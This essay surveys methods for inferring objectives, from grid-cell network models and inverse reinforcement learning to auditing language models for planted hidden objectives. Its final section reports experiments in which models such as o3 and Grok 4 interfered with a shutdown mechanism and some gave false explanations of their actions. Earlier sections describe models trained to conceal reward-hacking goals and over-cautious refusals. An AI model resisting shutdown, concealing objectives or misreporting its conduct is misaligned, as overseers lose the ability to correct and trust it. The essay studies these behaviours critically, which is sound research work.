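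Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a different objection in 2011, that Bayesian models leave out the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Zednik and Jäkel explain this objection using three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry them out. A participant who calculates odds and one who compares each bar with a remembered 11 cm bar will give identical answers. If the experimenter makes 73% of the bars A, the first participant should gradually move her switch point to 11.5 cm, while the second will stay at 11 cm unless she learns a new comparison.

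According to Zednik and Jäkel, Bayesian researchers increasingly start from the ideal observer and then propose testable steps and mechanisms. When they do, they answer Jones and Love's objection. But Zednik and Jäkel concede that this approach involves a "rather unprincipled application of tweaks and heuristics", and that different researchers may reach conflicting explanations.

### Grid cells in trained networks

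When a task is too complicated for anyone to calculate the best solution, researchers can train an artificial neural network on it. Cao and Yamins (2021) defend this approach in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, using vision as an example. When researchers trained networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, activity in the networks' layers predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, even though the networks were not trained on recordings of neurons.

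Cao and Yamins argue that such a match is explanatory when the task allows only one kind of good solution, because any system that does the task well must then have certain features. If many dissimilar solutions work, the brain's solution may be largely an accident of history. Researchers can investigate how much solutions vary by training many networks and seeing how often the same features appear.

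Grid cells, which are neurons in a region of the mammalian brain called the medial entorhinal cortex, became a test of the approach. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell fires at many places, which together form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules. Lattices in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, and the spacing differs between modules. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person might do in a dark room.

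Starting in 2018, several teams trained recurrent networks, whose units influence one another over time, to do path integration. They reported finding grid cells among the units. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, lists among its main findings that networks trained this way develop hexagonal grid cells if their firing rates cannot be negative. These results seemed to explain why brains have grid cells.

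In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how much the result depended on other choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position along paths through a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the training method and the form in which the network reported its position. A network counted as having learnt the task if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit was sufficiently grid-like. Most networks learnt the task, but few had anything like grid cells, even though the search concentrated on designs close to those that had produced them before.

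Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the form in which they had to output their position. Grid cells did not develop in networks that output coordinates, or in networks that had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each most active at one spot and smoothly less active farther from it. They appeared when each of these targets was a narrow bump of activity minus a broader one, which put a ring of suppression around the spot that real place cells don't have.

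A short calculation shows how these targets favour a lattice. Any pattern in space is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Take a bump of width $\sigma$ and subtract one twice as wide, lowered so that both have the same volume. The strength of the wave with frequency $k$ is then proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$$

On its own, the first term, the narrow bump, is strongest at $k=0$, where activity is the same everywhere. Subtracting the wide bump removes that part and leaves a peak at $k \approx 0.96/\sigma$, a wave that repeats every $6.5\sigma$. For $\sigma = 12$ cm, one of the widths that produced grids, this is 78 cm. A network that reproduces the targets efficiently will favour waves of this length. When firing rates cannot be negative, a good combination is three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, which form a triangular lattice.

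Doubling the width of the targets doubles the length of the favoured wave. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the grid spacing in trained networks grew with the target width the programmer had chosen, so the spacing was not a prediction about brains. Almost all the networks had only one module. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several spots each and a range of sizes, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked their position accurately but developed no grid cells.

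In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that grid cells were present or absent exactly as their earlier theory predicted. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of fragility, because a theory gains support if it correctly predicts when an effect will disappear. But it also narrows the explanation, which now requires path integration combined with a particular kind of place cell, for which there is little biological evidence.

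Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory is about the targets, not path integration. Networks trained on these targets can develop grids even without information about movement. Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the theory's accuracy. For a general family of bumps with suppressed surrounds, most networks in the range where the theory allows grids did not develop them. In a dense search of that range, one setting produced good grids from one random starting point but not from two others. The two sides had partly been testing different things. The reply showed that grids survived when the target width varied from 11 to 13 cm, while Schaeffer and colleagues had varied it from 8 to 20 cm.

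### What path integration does explain

Later work gives path integration a more specific role. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that models optimised only to represent position efficiently can produce triangular lattices, but the lattices in one population are often rotated by 30 degrees from one another. In rats, the lattices in a module line up, and adding path integration to the task lines them up in the models too.

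Alignment makes path integration easier. If every cell in a module has the same lattice, shifted by a different amount, the network can work out which cell should fire next from which cell is active and which way the animal has stepped. The same rule works everywhere in the room. If the lattices had different orientations, the network would need to learn separate rules for different places.

Dorrell and Whittington tested the requirements separately by optimising small populations of simulated neurons. They used a linear score, which keeps rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, and a nonlinear score, which stops doing so:

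| | Linear score | Nonlinear score |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | Place cells | Cells with several irregularly placed spots |
| Position and path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

This is better evidence than a single network that resembles a brain, because each change to the task has its own effect on the solution. The result still depends on the number of neurons. When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells were the best solution under all four conditions.

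Even in a network that develops grid cells, path integration may not depend on them. Dorrell and Whittington report that two other teams found networks of the standard kind that could track their position without their grid cells. Cells with striped firing patterns seemed to track position instead, and the targets then favoured the formation of grids from the stripes. In rats, however, the measured connections between neurons fit a mechanism in which the grid cells themselves update the position.

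Animal experiments provide evidence that does not rely on optimality. In a 2018 study of mice, a genetic change disrupted grid cells while sparing other cells that respond to position, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington originally called such evidence "specific and strong". Reviewers for the journal *eLife* objected that other interpretations were possible, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the evidence.

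One reviewer also warned against using the same network both to find out what grid cells are for and to find the settings that produce them. If we adjust the settings until grids appear, the grids are weak evidence that we chose the right task. Dorrell and Whittington replied that almost all such theories have parameters, and that a theory that works only for particular values can still be useful. That is true, but those values then need independent support, as the prior for fast movement did.

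A network can also predict neural recordings well without sharing the brain's solution. A 2021 study reported that path-integrating networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in networks of this kind, and suggested that the method of comparison might explain the high scores. The method models each real neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the artificial units' activities, so a network with more varied activity provides more patterns to combine. Among the designs they compared, those with more varied activity did score higher. They cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but two other groups found similar correlations in studies of vision and hearing. The comparisons that Cao and Yamins cite for vision also use weighted sums.

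### Recovering the task from the neurons

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, propose inferring a circuit's task from its activity instead of guessing it. They treat each neuron as an agent whose only choice is whether to fire, and apply inverse reinforcement learning. The investigator observes which neurons are active at each moment and what input the network receives. The method returns a reward for every combination of activity and input.

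To infer what a network of neurons optimises, Chalk and colleagues have to assume that the neurons all maximise the same reward and do so perfectly, each taking full account of how the others behave. They also assume that the network's next state depends only on its present one, and that the only constraint on the neurons is a limit on how much each one's activity can depend on the other neurons and the input. Given these assumptions, the reward is generally unique, apart from its scale and an added constant.

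They tested the method on simulated networks whose rewards they knew. In one test, eight neurons received a reward of 1 for producing exactly two spikes in response to one input and six in response to another. The reward was hard to guess from the neurons' activity, but the method recovered it with enough data. The inferred reward also predicted how the neurons' responses would change if one input became rarer or some of the cells died, provided the network adapted optimally.

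When there is no external input, Chalk and colleagues can write the answer as a formula. Leaving out the scale and the constant, the reward for a pattern of activity $\sigma$ is

$$r(\sigma) = \sum_i \log \frac{p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})}{p(\sigma_i)}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the state of neuron $i$, firing or silent, and $\sigma_{/i}$ is the state of all the other neurons. Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and are in the same state 80% of the time. The formula gives $2\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.94$ when they match and $2\log(0.2/0.5) = -1.83$ when they don't, so it implies that the network's goal is for them to match. But it would give the same answer if they matched only because of an accident of wiring that served no purpose. The calculation assumes that the network is optimising something, so it can't show that the network is doing so.

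Checking predictions about changed conditions is a better test. Chalk and colleagues simulated a ring of twelve neurons with a reward for having exactly four neighbours active together, then inferred the reward under three assumptions about its form. All three versions fit the true reward reasonably well. But when the coding cost rose, the version that assumed the reward depended only on the total number of active neurons failed to predict the network's new behaviour.

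Larger networks need such assumptions because the number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron, from 256 for eight neurons to about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Real circuits also have constraints that the method leaves out, such as the energy needed to fire, and may adapt only partly to new conditions. If a prediction fails, the investigator will not know whether the inferred reward was wrong or the circuit had not fully adapted.

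Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues, including Tkacik, developed a method in 2021 for systems that may be only partly optimal. It starts from a proposed utility $U(\theta)$, which says how well the system would perform with parameters $\theta$, and gives each setting a prior probability

$$P(\theta \mid \beta) \propto e^{\beta U(\theta)}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, good and bad settings are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the best ones. The data show which values of $\beta$ are plausible, and whether zero is among them.

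How strongly a near-optimal result suggests optimisation depends on which alternatives we compare it with. The participant who switched at 11.5 cm sorts 81% of the bars correctly, close to the maximum of 84%. But if $\beta$ were zero and her switching point could have been anywhere from 8 to 14 cm, she would still have had a one in six chance of doing at least as well. Ten independent participants who all came as close would be strong evidence, because the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 60 million. If we had considered only switching points from 10 to 12 cm, that probability would be one in 1,024.

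The method tests a utility the investigator has already proposed, so a good result does not rule out another utility with the same optimum. A participant who wanted to say "A" and "B" equally often would also switch at 11 cm. To find out whether she was doing that or trying to avoid mistakes, the experimenter could make 73% of the bars A. She should then move her switch up to 11.5 cm if she is trying to avoid mistakes, or down to about 10.4 cm if she is trying to balance her answers.

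## Can a language model's objective be recovered from its outputs?

Language models are among the subjects best suited to inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers can get millions of answers from a model, while a psychologist studying how someone sorts bars may get a few hundred. Researchers can also repeat a question as often as they like, and can often put the same question to the version of the model from before its final training.

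*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process with the reward missing. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. For example, if the state is "The color of the sky", the action "is" changes it to "The color of the sky is". Each token is added to the end of the text, so an observer knows the transition function exactly. He can't make the kind of mistake that misled the observer of the footbridge, at least until the model uses tools or talks to people, whose responses he can't predict. He still has to choose a discount factor. If it is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, and if it is lower, the shorter answer is worth more.

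Many researchers instead treat the whole answer as a single action, which removes the sequence and the discounting. In both versions, the tuned model is the demonstrator, like the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The model before tuning shows what the demonstrator would have written without the extra training.

### The reward implied by two models

Developers often tune chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model to score well on it. They also penalise the language model for departing from a reference model, usually the version they started with, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen. For a prompt $x$, the tuned model $\pi$ should maximise

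$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

where $y$ runs over all possible answers and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

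$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

To check that $\pi_r$ is the best policy, we can substitute this expression for $r$ into the quantity to be maximised. It becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

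Suppose a user asks for a film to watch. The reference model recommends a drama 99% of the time and a documentary 1% of the time, while the tuned model recommends them 90% and 10% of the time. Tuning raised the odds of a documentary from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11. With $\beta = 0.1$, the documentary's reward is therefore higher than the drama's by $0.1 \times \log 11$, or 0.24. The tuned model still recommends mostly dramas because of its earlier training, so someone who saw only that model would think its reward favours dramas.

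The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both films. Rewards of 0.24 and 0 fit the two models as well as 100.24 and 100 do. Rafailov and colleagues treat such rewards as equivalent, because they lead to the same preferences between answers and the same tuned model. They might not be equivalent for a system that could choose between a conversation about films and one about tax, since the missing term could then determine which it chose.

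Rewards for individual tokens are more ambiguous. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that in this setting each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal $Q$, the table of values for every token at every point. But the two models' probabilities show only how much better one token is than another at the same point, after allowing for the reference model. They don't determine the value of each partial answer, so a total of 0.24 might all come with the first token of the recommendation, or be split into 5 for the first token and −4.76 for the last. This is potential shaping again, and over a whole answer the shaping terms cancel except the one for the prompt.

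We can apply the formula to any two models, whatever made them different. If a developer further pre-trained a model on cookery books, the log ratio would amount to a reward for recipes, even though the training used no reward. To interpret the log ratio as a training objective, we need to know that the developer used the penalised procedure and that training came close to the optimum.

An implied reward can also be high for answers that the model never gives. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of routes through networks of points. In each pair, only one route visited every point once and returned to the start. Training raised the implied reward of these correct routes. For new networks, the implied reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the models generated no correct routes. If training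 raises the probability of a right answer from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log ratio for that answer is high, but someone reading the outputs will still almost never see it.

Razin and colleagues found that these implied rewards depend heavily on exact wording. Raising the reward for one answer can leave the reward for another with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. Reward models that score an answer from the network's internal representation of it usually did better than implied rewards on paraphrased or translated answers, but not when the subject changed to maths or code. An investigator who wants a general description of what tuning rewarded may therefore prefer to fit a separate reward function to the outputs.

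### Recovering a reward for harmless text

A reward that is good enough for imitating a demonstrator is not necessarily the demonstrator's own, and the same is true of language models. Researchers have often taken success at predicting a tuned model's answers, or at training a new model to behave like it, as evidence that they had found the reward its developers used.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text such as insults and threats. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew which objective they were trying to recover. They then fitted a new reward to score harmless text higher than toxic text. This reward was a weighted sum of the numbers the untuned model computes when it reads a text.

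The fitted rewards classified 84% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. However, the researchers seem to have fitted them to online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, using these as stand-ins for the outputs of a perfectly tuned model. If so, the result shows that a weighted sum of these numbers can separate toxic comments from harmless ones, but it doesn't show what either model learned from tuning. A smaller demonstration did use outputs from before and after tuning, on sentences ending in a kind or insulting adjective. Its fitted reward had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the true reward.

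Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the fitted rewards. With the smaller model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. With the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, almost the same as the 22.2% under the original reward, but there was very little change in behaviour to reproduce.

Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of 60 passes through the training data. Eight of the smaller model's rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some gave toxic sentences heavy penalties while others gave harmless sentences large bonuses. If silence earned zero, the first kind would encourage a model to stay silent and the second would encourage it to speak. The researchers consider this variety a strength because each reward might reflect a different human preference, although the rewards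 came from different stages of fitting rather than from different people.

### Better predictions from a worse reward

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) fitted rewards directly to outputs. For each of several small models, they collected 20,000 pairs of completions, each with one from before tuning and one from after. Their method, Failure-Aware IRL, focuses on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward learns only from these pairs, under a stricter requirement to separate them.

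They compared each fitted reward with the toxicity classifier that had supplied the true one, after removing differences of scale and starting point. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and two unrelated sets of scores with bell-shaped distributions would be about 1.4 apart. The F1 score measures how well the reward classifies answers, with 1 as the maximum. These are the results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model:

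| Method | F1 score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum-entropy, with failures found from true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum-entropy, with failures found from the fitted reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was further from the true reward than either standard method. In the paper's table, the version that came closest to the true reward needed labels that an auditor would not normally have. This contradicts the paper's text, where the version that finds its own failures has the smallest distance.

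Patel and colleagues prove that their stricter requirements leave fewer possible rewards, and conclude that this reduces ambiguity. That helps only if the true reward is still among those left. If two completions are equally harmless, the true reward gives them the same score, and a method that requires a wide gap between them will exclude that reward.

The fitted reward was still useful for training. On another small model, it reduced the rate of toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

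### How much ambiguity is left?

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over reward weights instead of a single best fit. They divided their pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances (the log-determinant of the posterior). For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this sum was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Accuracy at picking the tuned model's answer was nearly the same, at 76.0% and 75.2%.

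Bou and colleagues conclude that the extra rounds effectively eliminated the ambiguity, but a difference of 701 is less impressive when divided among all the weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal state, the typical standard deviation fell by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive together or in rounds, so the extra certainty must have come from additional pairs or from their approximation of the posterior.

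The posterior also depends on the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, a restriction the researchers acknowledge. With enough data, it will contract around some set of weights even if that assumption is false.

Their measure of uncertainty did help detect unfamiliar text. When they inserted irrelevant marker words into prompts, the variance of the reward separated the resulting outputs from ordinary ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. They also cite a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and distance from the training data as evidence that the uncertainty is genuine. But when a reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance grows with the size of those features, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed.

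Training a new model on the fitted reward was a more demanding test. When trained on the reward from the first round, the model learnt to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no insults but make no sense. When trained on rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward.

### Taking a reward apart

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined what a recovered reward consists of, looking for reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward. For example, a model may write long answers because the reward model scores them higher even when they are no better. To test their method, they tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and tried to reconstruct each one from the outputs.

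The reconstruction trains a network to give the highest score to the tuned model's answer when it is shown alongside four answers from the original model. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a particular answer is the tuned model's is proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and so to $e^{r/\beta}$, because the prompt's term is the same for all five answers and cancels. In the film example, an ideal network shown one documentary and one drama would give odds of 11 to 1 that the documentary came from the tuned model, the same factor as before. The network can therefore approximate the implied reward without access to either model's probabilities.

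The reconstructed rewards agreed with the known ones on 84–88% of pairs, and their rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. Beigi and colleagues then used the rewards to train new copies of the original model. They compared this with imitation of the tuned model's answers and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which adjusts a model to favour the better answer in each pair without fitting a separate reward:

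| Model | True reward earned | KL divergence from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 0.0458 |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 0.0442 |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 0.024 |
| DPO | 4.52 | 0.018 |
| Tuned model | 4.55 | 0 |

Training on the reconstructed reward achieved 94% of the possible gain in true reward but closed only about half the distance in behaviour. DPO did better on both measures, so an investigator can reproduce a model's behaviour very well without writing down a separate reward.

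The reconstructed reward is useful because researchers can take it apart. Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the reward network's last step is a weighted sum of this activity, each score can be split into contributions from individual features. The researchers then looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to answers already labelled as hacked, flagging any that were more than two standard deviations above their usual contribution. For example, a feature that usually adds 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would be flagged if it added 0.5 to hacked answers, which is three standard deviations above usual.

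For a model that wrote too much, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For an over-cautious model, it flagged features for refusals, hedging and safety phrases. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the over-cautious model with a penalty on the flagged features, its refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusal rate for harmful requests rose slightly.

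This is better evidence than a set of plausible labels, because removing the flagged features from the reward changed behaviour in the expected direction. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so somebody must already know what the hack looks like. The features also belong to the reconstructed reward network, and the language model itself may have nothing corresponding to them. Beigi and colleagues say they need only a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward.

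In *Inside You Are Many Wolves*, Murthy and colleagues (2025) made the result readable in a different way, by choosing the possible values in advance. They used a cognitive model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In this model, someone commenting on a friend's bad cake balances being informative against sparing the friend's feelings, and the words they choose are used to estimate how much weight they give each goal. They found that reasoning models gave more weight to being informative than to sparing feelings. In open models, the balance between these goals shifted most in the early stages of training, and the choice of base model and pre-training data had more lasting effects than the feedback data or the tuning method.

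These weights are easy to understand because psychologists decided what they stand for, but the fit can't uncover a value that nobody included. If a language model praises the cake because praise scored well in training, the cognitive model will still attribute the praise to concern for feelings. Murthy and colleagues had no independent record of the language models' values to check the weights against.

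### Objectives hidden from the investigators

The researchers who recovered a reward for harmless text already knew that the objective concerned toxicity. They chose prompts likely to produce toxic text and compared models that differed mainly in how often they produced it. An auditor who doesn't know the objective also has to work out what to test for.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave auditors this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had only read about. A separate habit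 for each bias would not have extended to these new cases, so this is evidence that the model had a common objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining the network with sparse autoencoders, and writing prompts designed to get round the concealment.

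The fourth team came closest to working from outputs alone, but one failure doesn't show that the task was impossible. The other teams had an advantage that real auditors may lack, because the training data contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. If a model acquires a goal by accident, there may be no document that describes it.

*AuditBench*, published in February 2026, lets researchers run such tests many times. It contains 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, all trained not to confess when asked. The behaviours include excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigates each model with a chosen set of tools, so researchers can compare its success rates with different sets.

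The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only outputs. Some tools that performed well in separate tests did not improve the agent's results, so a tool's usefulness also depended on how well the agent used the evidence it provided. The agent had more trouble with models that had learnt their behaviour from example conversations than from invented documents. More thorough training against confession also made models harder to audit.

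These results are compatible with the failure of the team that had only prompts. An automated tool can try far more prompts than a few people can, and noticing that a model defers to users is easier than finding one aim behind dozens of odd habits. Noticing deference also reveals less about the model's objective, because a model might defer to users for several different reasons.

### Traces of narrow training

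Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) on a narrow subject. They gave both versions random, unrelated text and measured the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to a model's activity as it wrote, the model produced text similar to the fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only send prompts.

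Minder and colleagues found such traces in several families of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including models trained on invented documents containing false facts. They suspect overfitting is the cause. If every training example concerns the same subject, a constant push towards that subject improves the training score whatever the prompt. The traces largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data.

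A commercial chat model learns from a wide range of tasks, so an unintended goal acquired in training may leave no comparable trace. Methods that compare outputs have a similar problem. In the toxicity experiments, the main difference between the two models was the one the researchers had rewarded. A chat model differs from its base model in tone, length, layout, accuracy and what it refuses to do, and a reward fitted to the contrast would mix all of these.

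The AuditBench results partly support this objection, because the models trained on invented documents were easier to audit. But the agent did best with tools that used only outputs, so readable traces in the models' internal activity can't explain all its successes. Researchers could make the test more realistic by mixing each planted behaviour's training data with a large amount of ordinary text. They would then have to check that the model still showed the behaviour, since otherwise an auditor who found nothing might be right.

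## Do language models that resist shutdown want to survive?

In July 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reported that some language models had interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so explanations of it can't be checked against a known objective, as they can when researchers plant one. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggested in its headline that the models might be developing a "survival drive".

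A machine that keeps itself running doesn't necessarily want to survive. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low because its designers built it to. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall gives this example in an article summarised in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* Nobody wrote a rule telling language models to resist shutdown, so researchers had to infer from experiments why they do it.

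### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Palisade gave each model simple maths problems and a computer in an isolated test environment. The model entered a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that the next such command would shut the computer down, leaving the task unfinished. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism.

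OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs, while Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never did. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the work to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviews the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), finds this resistance unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

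When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The figures for Grok 4 below come from Thorstad and from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*:

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
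| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it, with the instruction in the system prompt | 97% |

The system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, which models are supposed to put above the user's. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models consistently obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt. Live Science reported that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, but didn't mention where the instruction was placed. This omission makes strict wording look useless, although the strictest wording in the table reduced resistance to 2%.

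Moving a sentence from one message to another doesn't change what the model would lose by being shut down, so the difference between 72% and 97% must come from how Grok 4 handles instructions, whatever its motive for resisting them.

Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. But other models also resisted under some instructions. In Palisade's first report, OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 47% of runs despite being told to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

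### What Palisade claimed

Palisade's first report raised a survival drive only as a possibility, as it did the idea that models were imitating people or fictional AIs, and described two tests. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Telling the models that the computer held their only copy, and that they would never run again if shut down, increased resistance in every model tested.

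The second result is what we would expect if the models wanted to survive. However, Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional. The warning would also fit a story about a machine that refuses to die, so a model acting out such a story might react the same way.

Palisade also asked the models to explain their behaviour. They often said they had wanted to finish the task, but some of their explanations were clearly false. One model claimed to have followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told the opposite. Others said they had put the developer's instructions above the user's. If that had been the reason, they should have complied more often when the developer's message told them to allow the shutdown, but they complied less often.

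In a later update, quoted by Live Science, Palisade's researchers said survival behaviour and unclear instructions "can't be the whole explanation". They thought it most likely that reinforcement learning had taught some models to prioritise completing tasks over following instructions carefully, but said this needed further work. The experiments varied the instructions, not the training, so they could not test this explanation directly.

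### What happens when shutdown has priority

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the same behaviour in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment, in which the model had to fetch several maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, it received a warning that fetching another would shut it down. An obedient model would therefore lose its work before submitting anything.

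They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and recorded how often its next action was to fetch another problem, and so accept the shutdown:

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction to allow it, with priority over all others | 100% |
| The same priority, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
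| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediately accepting the shutdown as non-compliance, including submitting the answers early or saving them. The 7% therefore does not mean that Gemini resisted in the other 93% of runs. Palisade's measure would not count a model as resisting if it looked around first and then accepted the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's stricter measure makes the 7% look worse, but it also makes the 100% results more convincing, because the model complied without doing anything else first.

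Gemini's chain of thought suggested why it hesitated in the other runs. After the warning, it often wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. It also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Another copy of Gemini, whose classifications people partly checked, found this suspicion in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one. Those percentages imply that the instruction reduced the number of non-compliant runs without the suspicion from about 620 to about 20, but the number with it only from about 310 to about 140.

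One reader objected that the instruction was hardly ambiguous. Someone told to do a maths quiz, and to let go of their pen if anyone tries to take it, wouldn't hide the pen. Someone on the DeepMind side replied that the situation was like an escape room. If a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game, a player may reasonably think the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game.

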